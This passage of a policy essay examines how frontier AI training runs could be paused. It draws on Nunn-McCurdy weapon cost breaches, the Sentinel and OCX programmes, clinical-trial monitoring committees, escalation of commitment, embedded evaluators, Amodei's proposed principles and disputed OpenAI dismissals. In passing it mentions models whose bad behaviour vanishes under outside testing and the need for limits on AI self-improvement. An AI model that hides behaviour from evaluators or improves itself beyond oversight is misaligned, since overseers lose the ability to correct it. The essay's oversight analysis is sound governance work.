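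Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The two views are compatible because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits, so delaying one model by six weeks may delay later advances by much less.

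Lifland's estimates suggest that a modest waiting period can delay automation more than a single long pause, because the wait applies again to each new model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

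The number of days gained is also an incomplete measure of a pause. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model's weights much harder to steal, the pause could reduce risk considerably even if it delayed dangerous capabilities by only three days. If the security work would have gone just as quickly without a pause, the benefit would be close to that of the three-day delay alone. To tell which happened, an outsider would need to know what Anthropic planned to finish by January and how much of it was complete when pretraining began.

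## Who has the power to stop a programme, and why programmes continue

In nearly all the pauses of 2026, the company that stopped the work also decided when to resume it. Even a precise criterion may have little effect if the people who apply it can waive it and would rather continue. The United States has had a numerical limit on the cost growth of weapon programmes since 1982. Programmes often exceed it, but the Pentagon rarely ends them as a result.

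### A stop rule with numbers

The Nunn-McCurdy Act, named after a senator and a representative, applies to a programme's unit cost, which is roughly its total cost divided by the number of weapons. Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a report by Congress's own research staff, gives two levels of breach. Growth over either baseline is enough:

| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
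|---|---:|---:|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

After a significant breach, the Pentagon only has to report to Congress. After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must end the programme or certify, within 60 days of the cost report, that it meets five conditions. It must be essential to national security, have no acceptable cheaper alternative, and matter more than the programmes whose funding will be cut to pay for it. The new cost estimate must be reasonable, and the management must be able to control costs.

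Congress added the original baseline in 2006. Before then, a weapon's cost could rise by 24%, and by another 24% after the weapon received a new baseline, without a critical breach, even though the weapon now cost 54% more than first planned. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counts seven breaches in the cost reports for 2004 and 17 in those for 2005, the first to reflect the new rule. Thirteen of the 17 were measured against the original baseline.

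In 2009, Congress made termination the default after a critical breach. This puts the burden of proof on the programme.

The law has all five parts of the yardstick, but its exception is much vaguer than its limits. The exception uses "reasonable" and "adequate", two words that INCOSE tells requirements writers to avoid, and a determined official could call almost any major weapon essential to national security.

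The Congressional Research Service counted 24 critical breaches under the Nunn-McCurdy Act from 2007 to 2015 and named three programmes that the Pentagon ended after a breach: a reconnaissance helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of Army radios. That is one termination for every eight breaches. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts the number of terminations since 2007 at four, but it seems to include a missile programme that ended in 2001. The law's influence could be somewhat larger than these counts suggest, since breaches may also have contributed to cancellations that officials explained in other ways.

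### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the US Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a silo-based nuclear missile that has been in service for more than 50 years. In January 2024, the Air Force notified Congress of a critical cost breach. That July, William LaPlante, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, certified that Sentinel met all five legal conditions for continuing the programme.

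The Department of Defense estimated that a modified version of the Sentinel nuclear missile programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than it had expected in 2020. Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, reports a cost of about $160 billion, probably for the programme without those modifications.

LaPlante also revoked Sentinel's approval for full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. The plan then changed considerably, so the cost estimate that officials had judged reasonable in 2024 was for an earlier version. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos, but in spring 2025 it decided that building 450 new ones would be cheaper. By October 2026 it was considering buying land for up to 120 of them (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

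GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) reported in February that the cost was still uncertain and the software design unfinished. It put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late. The Air Force now expects to begin flight tests in 2027, according to Stassis's *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026).

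Sentinel lost its approval for full development and went more than two years without it, which forced the programme to replan but did not halt it. *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the programme still lacked a new approval on 5 December 2026, although an official expected one soon. Work had continued, and in September engineers assembled an inert missile upright on a test pad.

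The new approval will probably come with a new baseline, because the law allows the Pentagon to revise even the original baseline after a critical breach. If the new baseline is $140.9 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the next critical breach will come at about $176 billion, more than double the 2020 estimate.

Continuing may still have been the right decision. A limit on cost growth doesn't measure what a weapon is worth, and the alternative was to rely even longer on missiles that the Air Force may already have to keep until 2050. Some exception is therefore sensible. The problem is that the Pentagon both runs the programme and decides whether it qualifies for the exception.

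### What the law achieves

Representative David McCurdy expected the law to work mainly through embarrassment, because officials who had to report an overrun would also have to explain why the programme was still worth its new price. The law makes overruns much harder to hide and requires the Pentagon to investigate their causes. GAO thinks the Sentinel breach gave the Air Force a chance to fix basic problems, such as an unfinished design for the launch facilities.

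Breaches averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Better cost estimates and fewer new programmes may explain much of the fall, and few analysts credit the law itself.

The law often takes effect late. GAO found that nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to begin production, when a programme has fewer ways to change course. Up to 255 days can pass between a manager's first good reason to suspect a critical breach and the certification. At the doubling times estimated from METR's data, an AI model's time horizon could grow fourfold to fifteenfold in that time, so a similar law for AI would have to suspend the work during the review.

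Managers can also influence the measure. A Marine Corps helicopter programme reportedly cut a planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58 to avoid a critical breach. But a smaller order can also cause a breach. When the Pentagon almost halved its order for a small bomb, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the programme's fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs. The official unit cost therefore rose by 17%, which counted as a significant breach.

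A programme can continue for many years after a breach and still fail. In 2010 Raytheon won a contract to build OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites, which had a Nunn-McCurdy breach in 2016, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Space Force accepted the system in July 2025 after factory tests, then found serious problems when it tried OCX with the rest of the GPS network. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in April 2026, by which time it had cost about $6.27 billion.

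The U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) explains that officials compared the work remaining on the new control system, OCX, with what the existing system could do. This is a better basis for the decision than the money already spent, which nobody can recover. They also had a fallback, because the delays had led the Space Force to keep upgrading the old system for ten years. An AI company that stops a training run usually has a fallback too, since it can keep selling its previous model.

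### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action escalation of commitment. Barry Staw tested it on 240 business students in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Each student played an executive at a company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division would receive $10 million for research, while the others learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. On average, the division chosen first received:

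| Who made the first choice | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---:|---:|
| The student | $9.2 million | $13.1 million |
| A predecessor | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

In Staw's experiment, students gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it was failing. Staw's explanation was that they wanted to justify their earlier decision. But some may have thought that the weaker division needed the money more. Also, nobody in the experiment lost real money or a job.

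Later results are mixed. In 1993, J. Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek published seven comparisons with 365 participants and found little sign of the effect. In a 1990 study, Howard Garland and colleagues found that petroleum geologists became less willing to fund further drilling as the number of dry wells grew. But Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined many studies in a 2012 review and found that people escalate more when they are responsible for the original decision. The effect is probably real on average, but it depends a lot on the situation and on how clearly people can see that they are failing.

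Mark Keil, Joan Mann and Arun Rai studied the same behaviour in software projects for *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), by surveying professionals who audit information systems. The auditors' answers suggested that 30% to 40% of software projects escalate to some degree, but this is a rough estimate because hindsight may have affected their answers. The best predictor of escalation was a completion effect, in which people become keener to finish as the end seems closer. This is a particular danger in software, where a project can appear 90% complete for years.

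These findings support having someone who did not approve the work decide whether to stop it. That alone would not have changed much for Sentinel, because LaPlante took office in 2022, two years after the Pentagon approved full development, and had no earlier decision of his own to defend.

### How clinical trials separate the decision

Medical researchers often have a trial watched by a data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. The committee sees how patients on each treatment are doing, which the researchers running the trial usually don't see, and advises the sponsor whether to continue.

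The Women's Health Initiative compared oestrogen plus progestin with a placebo in 16,608 postmenopausal women. The trial was meant to last about eight and a half years. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the committee recommended stopping it because breast cancers had crossed a limit set in advance and a combined index showed more harm than benefit. The sponsor, part of the US National Institutes of Health, agreed. Women taking the hormones had about eight more cases of invasive breast cancer per 10,000 women per year than those taking the placebo.

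At that rate, few of the women or their doctors could have noticed the harm themselves. The committee could detect it because the trial had thousands of patients, a comparison group and an outcome that doctors could count. A frontier training run has none of these, and its first serious accident could be the one the company most needed to prevent. The committee only advises, so the arrangement also depends on a sponsor that is willing to follow its advice.

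Companies can still copy the separation of roles. Outsiders could receive the results of agreed danger tests at the same time as the company's managers, and advise on whether the training run should continue. The company would have to publish its reasons if it rejected their advice. The outsiders would need to be available within hours, because the six-monthly meetings common in long medical trials would be far too slow.

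### Why an AI company might carry on

Staw's theory concerns failing projects, but a frontier AI programme may be commercially successful when it becomes dangerous. Its leaders may then want to continue without making any psychological error, because they often hold shares in the company and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

Suppose a pause would cost a company $5 billion and reduce the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. That reduction in risk would be worth $10 billion to society. But if the company is worth $500 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so the reduction is worth only $2.5 billion to them. They would be better off without the pause even if the courts made the company pay for as much of the harm as it could afford.

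Competition adds to the pressure to continue, and Anthropic cited it when it dropped its unilateral promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. A company may be right that its rivals would carry on if it stopped, but each of those rivals can give the same reason for continuing.

Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its managers have also had to satisfy stock market investors, who can sell if growth slows. Employees with shares can watch the price every day. A listing also brings legal duties to inform investors, and Anthropic declared in a prospectus that its automated-research threshold had been met. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public mission against profit, so they are allowed to stop a programme but not obliged to.

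### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would report incidents, check that the company follows its safety commitments, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. By November, Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work there and that the White House accord on superintelligence encouraged similar steps elsewhere.

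An embedded evaluator could solve some of the problems METR has faced as an outside tester, such as having too little information to tell why a model's bad behaviour has disappeared. It could also learn of decisions before the company makes them. But if the company can end the arrangement, the evaluator has a reason to avoid conflict. Evaluators who share an office with a team for a year may also come to see its problems as the team does.

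Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. Even with legal powers, those supervisors don't always get results. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it collapsed. Its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. Evaluators at an AI company would have access but no such legal powers unless a law provided them.

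### Amodei's five principles and a public power to stop

On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for such a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or testers they license examine frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
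3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block matters most here because it is the only one of the five that would let someone outside the company halt a particular run. It would also bind every American company, so it would not put the careful ones at a disadvantage to the others. Amodei argues against relying on self-regulation because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

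"Unacceptable risk" would still need a definition. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a reasonable worry after the unexplained suspension of two Anthropic models in June. But that process wouldn't by itself make the standard clear. Nunn-McCurdy has deadlines, reports and five written conditions, and officials still have great freedom within them.

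A government may also want dangerous models for itself. Amodei believes democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. An official could use the same argument to let almost any run continue, much as LaPlante found Sentinel essential to national security. To address Chinese competition, Amodei proposes combining regulation with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and theft of models. If those controls worked, officials would have less reason to waive the safety rules, but the controls might not work for long.

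Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei hopes Anthropic can lead other companies to adopt better safety practices, and accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate, so the improvement may not be worth the faster race. He does agree with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter rules, and that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

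Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but the prospects for regulation are uncertain. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

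Companies could agree on common standards sooner. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to set shared safety rules and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, but acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult without government support. Under competition law, agreements between rivals to slow down are suspect, often with good reason, because they may raise prices. Agreements on how to test models are easier to defend than agreements on when to release them.

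POGO proposes a change to Nunn-McCurdy that would also suit AI. The Pentagon would need explicit approval from Congress to continue a programme after a critical breach, at least after several breaches. The body that wants the programme could then no longer grant itself the exception. Members of Congress have their own reasons to save weapons built in their districts, so this wouldn't remove the bias entirely. The arrangements compare as follows:

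| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-McCurdy | Pentagon, then Congress | Pentagon | Programme must end |
| Women's Health Initiative | Independent committee | Sponsor, on the committee's advice | Trial continues |
| Embedded evaluators alone | Company and evaluators | Company | Work continues |
| Amodei's power to block | Government or licensed testers | Government | Not specified |

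For AI, the last column could matter as much as the choice of decision-maker. An agency that is slow or short of experts delays a run if the company needs approval to start it, but lets the run continue if the agency has to order a stop. An approval rule would cause many false stops if it covered every experiment, so a law could reserve it for the largest runs and for those that have failed a test.

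### Whether staff can report a failed criterion

All these arrangements depend on information from people who work on the models. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why.

CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying an investigation confirmed that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. It did not publish details of what the researchers had shared.

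ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the researchers' account, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

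The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, especially ones that could help thieves steal a model, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. The published accounts don't describe anyone being dismissed for reporting that a particular run had failed a criterion, so the case is only indirect evidence about whether that would happen.

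The dismissals could still discourage such reports, whichever account is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's communication about them had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't easily tell what is safe to say to METR, and may decide to say less.

A company can reduce this uncertainty with a rule agreed in advance. For example, any employee who believes that a run has failed a criterion could give the embedded evaluator the test results and relevant records. The evaluator would be bound to secrecy and would have two working days to decide whether the run had failed. If it had, or if the evaluator missed the deadline, the company would pause the run. The company could still discipline someone who sent those records to a journalist or a competitor, but it would need an outside reviewer's consent to dismiss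 anyone for reporting to the evaluator.
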